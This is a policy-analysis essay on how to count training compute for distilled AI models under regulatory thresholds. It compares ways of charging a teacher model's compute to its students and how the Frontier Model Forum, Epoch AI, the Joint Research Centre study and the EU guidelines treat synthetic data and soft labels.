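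Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. The disclosure is not evidence that Anthropic distilled these models, or that a teacher's compute brought them under 10^26.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic also counted the compute its models spent writing training data, or the training of any teacher. In 机器之心's paraphrase, Kaplan says that the total compute for a single run no longer limits a model's capability, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. This wording is weak evidence either way on whether the total includes synthetic data. It might suggest that synthetic data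 is excluded, but the same list includes reinforcement learning, which McCandlish says is counted.

The answer could matter for a model near the threshold. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of counted training would pass 10^26 if generation added 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the example teacher would use to write 13 trillion tokens. For a model far below the threshold, only a very large amount of generation, or the addition of the teacher's training, could change the result.

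Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 机器之心. The lower threshold would probably bring many frontier models back under the laws, whatever the reason for their low totals. All five distilled models above would still fall below it unless some of their teachers' compute also counted.

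## Dividing a teacher's training compute among its students

The example model's total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, counting the student's own training, the teacher's generation and the grading. Training the teacher took another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An attribution rule can add all, some or none of the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The amount it adds is the student's charge.

### Six ways to set the charge

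Suppose the developer has used the teacher for four students in all, and the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, 10 trillion of them for this student. The last column shows how much the student's total rises if the developer uses one more FLOP to train the teacher.

| Charge | What it adds | Student's total (FLOP) | Rise per extra FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0 |
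| Full | All of the teacher's training | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Equal split | A quarter, for one of four students | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.25 |
| Output share | A tenth, for 10 of 100 trillion tokens | 1.66 × 10^25 | 0.1 |
| Extra cost | Only training the developer would otherwise have skipped | 1.3 to 4.9 × 10^25 | 0 to 1 |
| Maximum rule | Nothing; the larger of the teacher's and student's amounts replaces the sum | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1 |

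The first four allocations correspond to setting the teacher-training multiplier in Busbridge and colleagues' compute formula to 0, 1, 0.25 and 0.1, respectively.

All six totals lie between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26, so the choice of division method does not change this student's legal position. The choice would matter under a rule that left out generation and grading. The student's own training plus an equal split comes to 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, but its own training plus an output share comes to 7.2 × 10^24, which is below it.

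An equal split is easy to calculate, but it assigns as much compute to a student that learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers as to one that trained on trillions of tokens. It also leaves open whether the teacher's ordinary users count as a fifth recipient. If they do, each student's share falls from 9 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The output share works like a fixed mark-up on generation compute:

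Mark-up = 3 × teacher's training tokens ÷ tokens the teacher processes over its lifetime

For the example teacher this is 3 × 15 ÷ 100, or 45%. But nobody knows a teacher's lifetime output until its developer retires it. If the teacher had written only 20 trillion tokens when the student was finished, the student's share would be half and its total 3.1 × 10^25. That total would fall for as long as people kept using the teacher, so a regulator would have to accept either a forecast or a figure that keeps changing. Some estimating is probably unavoidable. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would let a developer that queries someone else's closed model estimate the compute from context and market value, an approach they compare to "fair value" estimates in financial accounting.

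Counting only the extra compute used to train the teacher for a student, the student's share is zero if the developer needed the teacher for its chatbot anyway, and 3.6 × 10^25 if it trained the teacher for this student alone. If the chatbot needed only 10 trillion tokens of training and the developer added the last 5 trillion for the student, the share is 1.2 × 10^25 and the student's total is 2.5 × 10^25. This is close to how a company would decide whether the training was worth paying for, but outsiders can't check what it would otherwise have done. The method can also leave the teacher's compute uncounted. If any three of the four students would have justified training the teacher, dropping one would have saved no compute, so each student's share is zero.

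The maximum rule comes from a different problem. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They recommend counting 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, arguing that the combination mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. They warn that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The rule has the same weakness when applied to distillation. A teacher and a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay under the EU threshold, although their combined training used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

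### The argument for a charge

The case for adding some of the teacher's training has four steps.

1. Laws count training compute because it indicates capability.
2. A distilled student is more capable than its own compute would predict.
3. The difference came from the teacher.
4. Adding the teacher's training compute therefore makes the total a good indicator again.

The first step is only loosely true. Erben and colleagues describe compute as weakly correlated with average performance over many tasks and unreliable for any single task, and reinforcement learning has weakened the correlation further. But someone who rejects this step has a reason to doubt any compute threshold, regardless of which compute it counts.

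The evidence for the second step is stronger for particular skills than for general ability. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues add that such small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

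The best evidence for the third step is DeepSeek's comparison of two copies of one base model, in which the copy that learned from R1 did better. Alibaba's QwQ-32B suggests that a developer could have reached similar scores by other means, but the third step concerns only where these students actually got their ability.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Those steps show that the student's own compute is too low a figure, but not by how much, and the right correction could be far from the teacher's training compute.

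### Whether adding compute repairs the measure

Adding only the compute used to generate a student's training data can leave the student's compute figure almost unchanged. Creating the fine-tuning data for the R1 students took 5,000 hours on H800 chips, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model. At 5 to 20% utilisation, that is 0.9 to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which should include the answers DeepSeek discarded. The higher figure is only 0.1% of the 32-billion-parameter student's training compute, yet that student did much better on AIME than a copy trained without a teacher.

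An output share does no better in this case, because it only adds a fixed percentage to the compute used to generate the student's data. If R1 generated 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, that percentage would be about 45%, so the added compute would still be very small when generation took very little. This method assigns a lot of compute to students that train on trillions of teacher-written tokens, even though they may learn only a little from them, and a negligible amount to students that gain a great deal from a few billion tokens of worked solutions.

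Attributing all of a teacher's training compute to each student gives every student a higher total than its teacher, because the student's own compute is added to the teacher's. Yet students are usually weaker than their teachers. The smallest R1 student, for example, does far worse than R1 on GPQA Diamond but would rank above it in compute. Busbridge and colleagues did find that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers.

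Their scaling law supports the same conclusion. When the total includes the teacher's training, distillation never beats ordinary training with the same compute. They say this should be expected, since otherwise training through a second model would work better than optimising the first one directly. A student whose total includes all of the teacher's training is therefore at best as good as an ordinary model with the same total, and usually worse. For the soft-label version of the example model, the law predicts the loss of an ordinary model of the same size trained with 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all of the teacher's training gives 5.56 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times as much. Even with none of it counted, the student's own training and the soft labels come to 1.96 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much. The prediction is a long extrapolation, but counting all of the teacher's training would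 be right only if the teacher saved more than ten times as much training as the law predicts.

The law compares models trained with the same methods, so counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student can still give too low a figure if the teacher's developer was unusually efficient. R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student together took about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, using Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which is below the EU threshold. If distillation made the student as capable as an ordinary model trained with three times the student's own compute, the right figure would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

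Shared charges have another defect: they change when the student doesn't. With an equal split, the example model's total is

1.3 × 10^25 + 3.6 × 10^25 ÷ number of students

If the teacher's training compute were split equally, one student would have a total of 4.9 × 10^25, four would have 2.2 × 10^25 each, and forty would have 1.39 × 10^25 each. Yet the first student is no less capable after the developer trains the fortieth. A developer close to a threshold could also train a few students that need little compute, just to reduce the share of the teacher's compute counted toward each student. If the rule counted only the student's own training and an equal share of the teacher's, six students would be enough to bring the example model under 10^25.

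An equal split makes sense for estimating how much compute the whole industry used, because the amounts attributed to the students must then add up to no more than the teacher's training compute. That limit is unnecessary for regulation, because a threshold applies to one model at a time. If four students are all highly capable because of the same teacher, all four totals can reasonably reflect its training compute.

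Charging a student for the ordinary training that its teacher replaced would repair the measure. In the soft-label example, that amount is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the teacher's training compute. But finding the amount for a real model means training comparison models without the teacher, at a scale where each one is expensive. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone could find it even with full access to every developer's records. They argue that nobody can reliably trace how compute used on one model improves the data that model generates for another, and that a measured gain in benchmark scores would still not convert into FLOP.

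Casper and colleagues also count the teacher to stop developers from lowering a reported total by moving compute out of the final training run, a reason that does not depend on the fourth step. The last column of the first table shows how well each charge does this. A full charge removes the advantage of moving a FLOP to the teacher, an equal split among four students removes a quarter of it, and no charge leaves all of it. The maximum rule also removes the advantage once the teacher is larger than the student, and it ranks students level with their teachers instead of above them.

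I find this a better argument for a full charge or the maximum rule than the argument from capability. Under either, however, a student with one billion parameters, made to run on a phone, would inherit at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the example teacher and be presumed to have the capabilities of the most advanced models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily its developer could show that it lacks them.

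### Chains of teachers

Suppose the example student then becomes a teacher and generates 10 trillion tokens for a second student, with the same grader checking the text. The second student is the same size as the first and, like the first, trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its own training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, generation takes 6 × 10^23 and grading takes 1.4 × 10^24, for a total of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In the table, each charge applies to the first student's entire total, and the split stays at a quarter and the output share at a tenth.

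| Charge | First student (FLOP) | Second student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Output share | 1.66 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Equal split | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Maximum rule | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Full | 4.9 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

This time, whether the student exceeds the EU threshold depends on how much of the teacher's training compute counts toward it. If none counts, a developer could stay under the threshold by inserting a small model between the large teacher and the final student. If each teacher's compute is split equally among its students, only a sixteenth of the original teacher's training compute counts toward the second student. If all of it counts toward every student, the total grows at each step, even if the students stop improving.

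Many developers will face a milder version of this, because they use each model to write training data for its successor. If the successor continues from the old model's parameters, the old model's training is already the first part of its own, so nothing more needs to be added. If the successor starts from scratch, the old model is a separate teacher, and counting its full compute each time would eventually include every earlier model in the company's line. How much this matters depends on how fast training compute grows. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If each model takes four times as much compute as the one before, all its predecessors together add at most a third to its own training compute, but if every model takes the same amount, the tenth model's total is ten times its own training compute.

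### Teachers and students trained together

Some teachers are still in training when they teach. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces imitations of real data, another learns to distinguish them from real data, and each improves in response to the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training compute of both networks in such cases, but would count only the forward passes of a teacher that no longer changes.

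Meta's Llama 4 models fall between these two cases. Behemoth was still being trained while it supplied probabilities to Maverick, but nothing suggests that it learned from Maverick. Behemoth's training compute already includes the forward passes the two models shared, so the labels from those passes took almost no extra compute. An estimate that attributes all of Behemoth's training compute to Maverick should not count those passes again as generation compute.

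### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Two models can also teach each other. Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their main example of compute that narrow accounting omits. They point out that V3 learned partly from R1, but its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute used to train R1.

R1 also depended on V3, in several ways that *DeepSeek-R1* describes:

- DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been through pre-training.
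- V3 rewrote solutions by R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, into the readable examples that began R1's training.
- V3 judged some of the answers that went into R1's fine-tuning data, and compared pairs of answers to train a reward model.
- Part of V3's own fine-tuning data went into R1's.

Applying a full charge mechanically gives no finite total here, because V3's total would include R1's, which would include V3's, and so on. Stopping after one step counts V3's pre-training twice. That pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding R1's total of about 3.4 × 10^24 gives 6.7 × 10^24, but nearly all of R1's total is the same pre-training.

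An estimator can avoid double counting by listing every separate training run behind a model and counting each one once. Erben and colleagues recommend this for merged models that share a base. For V3 and R1, this gives about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, half the total from mechanical addition.

DeepSeek reports that the work specific to R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, of which 101,000 went to R1-Zero, 5,000 to creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 to R1 itself. This is about 5% of the 2.788 million hours that V3 took. At 5 to 20% utilisation, it comes to between 0.3 × 10^23 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 to 3% of V3's pre-training compute.

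Epoch AI and Erben et al. both estimated the added training at around a fifth, which now looks far too high. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, which would be about 210 billion tokens if every answer had reached the maximum length. Generating these tokens, running a reference copy of the model over them and training on them takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP in all. This is 2.4% of V3's pre-training compute. Including the extra compute needed for long texts might double that figure or slightly more than double it.

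DeepSeek prices the 147,000 hours at $294,000, which would add only about 5% to V3's budget, so V3 is a weak example of the "large hidden costs" that Casper and colleagues describe. The true amount could be higher, because the hours exclude preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model and may also exclude the version of R1 that taught V3. That version must have been earlier than the released R1, which came out after V3 and relied on it.

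That order also removes the circularity, because no version of a model can learn from a later one. A record that names versions therefore gives each model a finite list of predecessors. The names "V3" and "R1" are too coarse for such a record. For example, the students' reasoning examples came from a checkpoint of R1 saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning, so R1's final stage contributed nothing to them.

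To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on text that earlier versions had helped produce, rather than continuing to train R1-Zero. R1-Zero therefore influenced R1 only as a teacher. A rule that doesn't count teachers' compute would leave R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours, over two-thirds of the training specific to R1, out of R1's total.

V3-Base may have had another teacher that DeepSeek did not choose. The company says it pre-trained the model on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Under a full charge or the maximum rule, a few such pages could add the entire training compute of a model that DeepSeek never ran. An output share would add almost nothing. That seems closer to the truth for stray pages, but an output share also adds almost nothing for R1's students.

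## Rules that count only computation tied to the student

A regulator can avoid dividing up a teacher's training compute by leaving the teacher out of the student's total. The narrowest rules count the computation that shaped the student's parameters and little else. Most of the information needed comes from one developer's training run, so the totals are fairly easy to calculate and check. But someone still has to decide which computation is tied closely enough to the student to count.

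### The Frontier Model Forum's end-to-end rule

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, defines a model in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) by which parts have trained together. If a developer combines several independently trained models and trains the combination further, the result is one model, and its total includes all the computation used to train the original models and the combination. Separately trained models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, have separate totals.

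The brief doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. Under this definition, a frozen teacher is not part of the student because the student's errors never change the teacher's parameters, so the teacher's training compute is clearly excluded. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs counts. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and the Forum leaves out these extra operations because they don't make the model more capable. That reason doesn't apply to a teacher's forward passes, which developers run to make the student more capable. The most likely reading is still that only the student's own training counts, which puts the example model's total at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP whether the teacher writes text or supplies soft labels.

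The Forum also excludes discarded branches, the versions of a model that a developer tries and abandons, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". That reason holds for ordinary failed experiments but not for an abandoned version that generates training data for its replacement, as R1-Zero did for DeepSeek's R1. The brief doesn't make clear whether information passed on this way is "explicitly included", and the answer determines whether over two-thirds of the chip-hours specific to R1 are counted.

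Two of the Forum's other principles could let developers leave out a little more computation. Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%. For the example student, that is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for the teacher to write about 225 billion tokens. If several variants of one pre-trained model exceed a threshold, the developer has to report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. A developer that fine-tuned copies of one large base model on different teachers' answers could therefore report only one copy in that period.

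### Epoch AI's statistics

Epoch AI counts compute to study trends rather than to enforce a law. As of November 2026, its database defines a model's training compute as "pretrain + finetune". *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, adds that this includes the compute for any pre-trained base model used as a component. The total for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would therefore include the pre-training of Qwen2.5-32B but nothing for its teacher, R1.

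Neither page mentions teachers or synthetic data. The exclusion appears in a footnote to Epoch AI's essay with Google DeepMind staff, which describes the estimates as an unweighted sum that omits "ancillary compute uses like synthetic data generation". The last entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the documentation dates from July 2025 and doesn't address the subject. Epoch AI seems to follow this convention in practice but never to have written it into its definitions.

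A narrow count doesn't require information about teachers, which is even harder to find than training compute figures. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models. Keeping the same definition also makes older and newer models comparable, at least in how much computation went into their own training.

For most models, leaving out the teacher probably matters less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of three. It estimates that phi-4's synthetic data took a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is well inside that range. For the example model, however, adding generation and grading multiplies the total by 3.6, and adding soft labels instead multiplies it by 5.4. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* relies on the same estimates, so the example model would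 not be on that list even though adding generation alone would take its total past 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's methods can also give different compute estimates for the same distilled model. When Epoch AI lacks details about a model's size and data, it may estimate training compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. A distilled student that scores unusually well would then get a higher estimate, which reflects some of what it learned from its teacher. If the developer published the model's size and token count, Epoch AI would use those instead, and the estimate would fall. Epoch AI marks which estimates come from benchmarks and warns researchers not to use them to study how compute relates to benchmark scores.

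### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's brief but think it needs additions to cover the "cumulative" compute that the EU AI Act refers to. Their study, which gives their own views and not the Commission's, proposes to count by default. All computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters counts, and a developer may leave something out only if it makes no such contribution. For unclear cases they ask two questions:

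- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs made for this model that depend on the model's current state?

Computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The student's forward and backward passes count because they update its parameters. The question about the model's state also covers computation that updates nothing by itself, such as the answers a model writes during its own reinforcement learning. The study also lists active learning, in which the developer chooses the next training data based on the model's performance, and distillation from a teacher that provides soft labels.

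For synthetic text that other models could use, Erben and colleagues count only the compute for training the student on it. They exclude the compute for generating the text and for training the model that generated it. They acknowledge that, according to the AI Act's preamble, synthetic data generation should count.

The study recommends that developers estimate compute both from parameters and from chip records, then take the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). Its annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the two means differ by little more than 1% when the estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4.

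Averaging the two methods is more of a problem when a rule excludes some of the computation. Suppose the example developer generates text and trains the student on the same chips and can't separate the hours. The chip records would give about 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, because they include the teacher's text generation, while the parameter formula would give 3.6 × 10^24. The geometric mean is 6.5 × 10^24, which measures neither the student's training nor the whole project. Erben and colleagues recognize this problem and advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques, but they go against that advice by excluding synthetic text. In practice, a developer that finishes generating text before it starts training can easily separate the hours.

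### The 20% allowance

A developer does not have to track minor operations in detail if together they take less than 20% of total training compute. Erben and colleagues chose this figure because it is roughly the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. They also note that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so an error of this size should rarely matter.

Leaving out compute would matter near a threshold. A developer that tracked 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and left out 2 × 10^24 would be within the 20% allowance, although the full total of 1.01 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold. The allowance is four times the Forum's 5%. Omissions always lower an estimate, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it.

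The 20% limit is high enough to exempt most of the synthetic data discussed so far, even if the study counted synthetic data in principle. Phi-4, which Epoch AI considers a fairly extreme case, would be right at the limit, because generation that takes 25% as much compute as pre-training makes up exactly 20% of the two combined.

The allowance also has little to do with how much an operation improves the model. On-policy distillation of the example student took 0.3% of the student's own training compute, and the data that made DeepSeek's students much better at mathematics took about 0.1% at most. Erben and colleagues recognise this problem in their preference-training case and propose letting the regulator demand a full count for any technique that worries it. That gives the regulator more information, but adding 0.1% to a total won't move many models across a threshold.

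### AlphaGo Zero

Erben and colleagues test their rule on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program is too narrow to fall under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it shows how much compute a rule can miss if it counts only parameter updates.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, in which AlphaGo becomes "its own teacher". Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and uses its neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the winner and the moves the search favored. The improved network then makes later searches stronger.

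According to Erben and colleagues' figures, choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. The ratio is this high because each search ran 1,600 simulations, with about one forward pass each, while training on a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Dividing 1,600 by 3 gives 533, close to the 540 above.

The totals for a whole run can be estimated from the numbers that Silver and colleagues published. Their longer run, with the larger of two networks, generated 29 million games and trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. If a game lasted about 200 moves, then:

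Self-play: 29 million × 200 × 5.4 × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Training: 3.1 million × 2,048 × 10^11 ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

The parameter updates account for only 0.2% of the computation, so the usual training formula, applied to the network, would miss almost all the computation that made the program strong. Epoch AI's definition does not fully settle which computation to count, because it allows estimates from either chip-hours or parameter updates, and here the two could differ by a factor of about 500.

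The study's rule counts the self-play for a convincing reason. Each search used the network as it was at that moment, so the games depended on the model's current state. Erben and colleagues also give a weaker reason, that the positions would lose much of their value if used to train an entirely different model.

Silver and colleagues came close to this when they trained four networks on a fixed set of games that AlphaGo Zero had generated after 72 hours of training. Some of the networks used the older design from AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The aim was to compare designs, and the data was good enough to reveal large differences. The new type of network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The experiment shows that data can depend on one model's state when it is generated and still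 be useful for training others. It doesn't show how much value the games lost in the transfer, since none of the four networks also learned from games of its own.

### Soft labels on the wrong side of the line

The table shows that two properties of data often don't go together: whether it depends on the student's current state, and whether other models can reuse it. Erben and colleagues treat these properties as if they went together.

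| Material | Depends on the student's state | Reusable for other models | Under the study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text a teacher writes in advance | No | Yes | Excluded |
| Soft labels from a frozen teacher on existing text | No | Yes, with the same vocabulary | Counted |
| A teacher's scores for text the student has just written | Yes | Very little | Counted |
| AlphaGo Zero's self-play games | Yes | Yes, to some extent | Counted |
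| Answers the student writes for preference training | Yes | Yes | Excluded |

Soft labels are the most important anomaly for distillation. A frozen teacher that runs over a fixed text gives the same probabilities whatever the student has learned, even if the student doesn't exist yet, and running the teacher doesn't update the student's parameters. The answer to both of the study's questions is therefore no, yet the study lists soft labels among the things that count.

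The study's annex doesn't resolve this. It lists three features of computation that a developer may exclude: it doesn't directly update the model's parameters, its outputs never feed into the calculations that do, and it could take place at any time without changing the result. Soft labels and teacher-written text are treated alike however many of these features are required. If one is enough, both are excluded, because generating them doesn't directly update parameters. If all three are necessary, both count, because the student trains on them.

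For the example model, the distinction decides whether the student exceeds the EU threshold. All figures are in FLOP.

| Rule | Teacher writes text | Teacher supplies soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, on the likeliest reading | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.96 × 10^25 |
| All generation counts | 1.16 × 10^25 | 1.96 × 10^25 |

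Under the study's rule, the soft-label student's total is more than five times that of the student that learned from text. The computation used to produce the soft-label student, excluding grading and the teacher's training, is only 1.7 times as large. A developer near the threshold would therefore have a reason to choose text, even when soft labels would teach the student more.

The study also includes processes "intrinsically linked to the training loop", so its rule could be read to cover soft labels only when the teacher runs alongside the student during training. But developers can easily move the teacher out of that loop. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a student with about 3.2 billion parameters in two ways. They ran the teacher at every step in one version, and in the other they ran it once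 beforehand and stored its 100 highest probabilities for each token. With stored labels, the student's training loss was nearly identical and each step took 18.5 seconds instead of 25.9. They could then reuse those labels in tens of experiments.

Storing labels for the example student's 20 trillion tokens would take about 12 million gigabytes, at 100 probabilities per token and six bytes per entry. A company that can afford the training run could probably manage that. If stored labels were exempt, the student's total would drop from 1.96 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although the teacher had done the same computation and the student had learned the same things. It is less certain that 100 probabilities per token would work as well in a long pre-training run, because Ryskulov and colleagues compared the methods on a small fine-tuning task.

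Others already share stored labels as they would any dataset. Arcee AI, an American company, couldn't run Llama 3.1 405B alongside a 70-billion-parameter student on its hardware, so it extracted the teacher's outputs in advance for about 500 million tokens. It also publishes ready-made outputs from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and recommends that most users of its distillation software start with these. Such labels are less widely reusable than text, because a student normally needs the same vocabulary as the teacher, but they aren't tied to one student.

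A developer can even collect soft labels while training the teacher. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes saving a nine-billion-parameter model's outputs as it trained on 400 billion tokens, which took no additional forward passes. With some adjustments, a student that learned from these labels did slightly better than one with ordinary training, though worse than one that learned from a finished teacher. The paper recommends the method for developers training a family of models in several sizes. If the example student's text included the 15 trillion tokens its teacher had trained on, the teacher would need new passes over only the other 5 trillion. The student's total under the study's rule would fall to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

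Whether teacher-written text counts can also depend on how the developer produces or uses it. If the example developer saved the teacher's probabilities for each token along with the text and trained the student on them, some or all of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used to write the text would count as producing soft labels instead of being excluded as synthetic data, even though the teacher did no extra computation. The computation could also count if the developer first tested a half-trained student and then asked the teacher for text on the topics where the student did poorly. That text would depend on the student's state, as in active learning, although another student with similar weaknesses could learn from it just as well.

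The study's dividing line works best for on-policy distillation, because the teacher's scores for one student's outputs have little use for anyone else. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes this method practical with very large teachers. But on-policy distillation usually uses little compute, so a line that handles it well but handles soft labels badly is least reliable where the most compute is involved.

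Erben and colleagues have doubts about this, and their annex lists distillation among its open problems. They think it needs separate treatment because it typically gives the student access to the teacher's internal outputs. That suggests a better reason for counting soft labels: a developer that can get them usually runs the teacher or works with its owner, so it can find out how much compute producing them took. But this reason concerns what developers can measure, and it applies equally to text from a teacher that the developer runs itself.

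### Reasons for leaving reusable data out

Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic text mainly because it remains usable after the training run, and a developer can store it, sell it or train quite different models on it. They therefore see generating it as closer to creating a dataset than to training a model. They compare it to text written by people, which nobody counts in FLOP.

This describes the data accurately but doesn't show that the compute used to generate it is irrelevant to a threshold. A student gains as much from a text whether or not another student is trained on it. Pre-trained base models also remain available after the run that produced them, and many developers may build on the same one, yet Erben and colleagues count a base model's training compute in full. They can reply that a base model's parameters become part of the final model, while a teacher's don't. That distinction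 is clear, but it would also exclude the compute used to produce soft labels.

They also argue that auditing is hard because it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A rule that depended on this information would reward developers for not checking. The argument is strong for text from the web or from other companies, but weaker when a developer runs its own teacher and can keep logs.

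The third reason is that data should be treated the same whether a developer generates it or buys it. If a developer had to count text it generated but not text it bought, it could lower its total by paying another company to run the same teacher. Excluding both removes that incentive. Counting both would too, but only if sellers disclosed their compute. Stored soft labels raise the same problem because a developer can download them as easily as text, and nothing in the study's rule justifies treating bought labels differently from bought text.

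Erben and colleagues would handle the resulting gap by adjusting thresholds. They regard better data, synthetic or not, as one way developers get more capability from the same compute, and they expect regulators to review the threshold as this happens. But a new threshold would apply to every model, including those that had no teacher. Lowering it enough to cover the example student, at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would also cover ordinary models that used the same compute but learned less from it.

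Their immediate recommendation, however, is to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and to rely on the Commission's power to designate other models individually. A rough ranking by own training compute may be good enough to identify the most advanced models, provided that they depend on teachers to a similar extent. The example model would be below the 10^26 threshold whether it was trained on text or on soft labels, and the study's inconsistency would matter only for much larger students.

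## The European Union's rule, which counts generation but not the teacher's training

The Joint Research Centre study advised leaving out synthetic text, but the European Commission counts the compute a teacher uses to generate a student's training data, including text the developer discards, unless the data is public. It does not count the compute used to train the teacher. The example model's total is therefore at least 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, although the student's own training took less than a third of that.

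### Recital 111 and the Commission's guidelines

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training but doesn't define the phrase. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, explains that the amount includes computation for anything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It doesn't mention distillation or teacher models.

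The details are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), mainly in paragraphs 118 to 123. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission applies this rule.

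| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training "parent" models (teachers) used in distillation | No |
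| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them, including failed attempts to generate data | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The exclusions are only examples, and the Commission notes that the list may change as technology evolves.

### Discarded samples, failed experiments and grading

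The Commission illustrates the rule on discarded data with a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to get those 10. For the example model, the developer therefore counts all 10 trillion tokens the teacher generated, not just the 2.5 trillion it kept.

Experiments in synthetic data generation don't count if they fail and the developer discards the results. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell a failed experiment from a batch with many rejected samples. Its reasoning suggests that discarded samples count if the developer chose the kept samples from the same batch. A trial run with a badly worded prompt would then not count if the developer deleted all of its output. The answer is less obvious for a hard problem that the teacher attempts a hundred times and never solves. If the example developer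 could describe 2 trillion of its 7.5 trillion discarded tokens as a failed experiment, its total would fall to 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies only above that figure.

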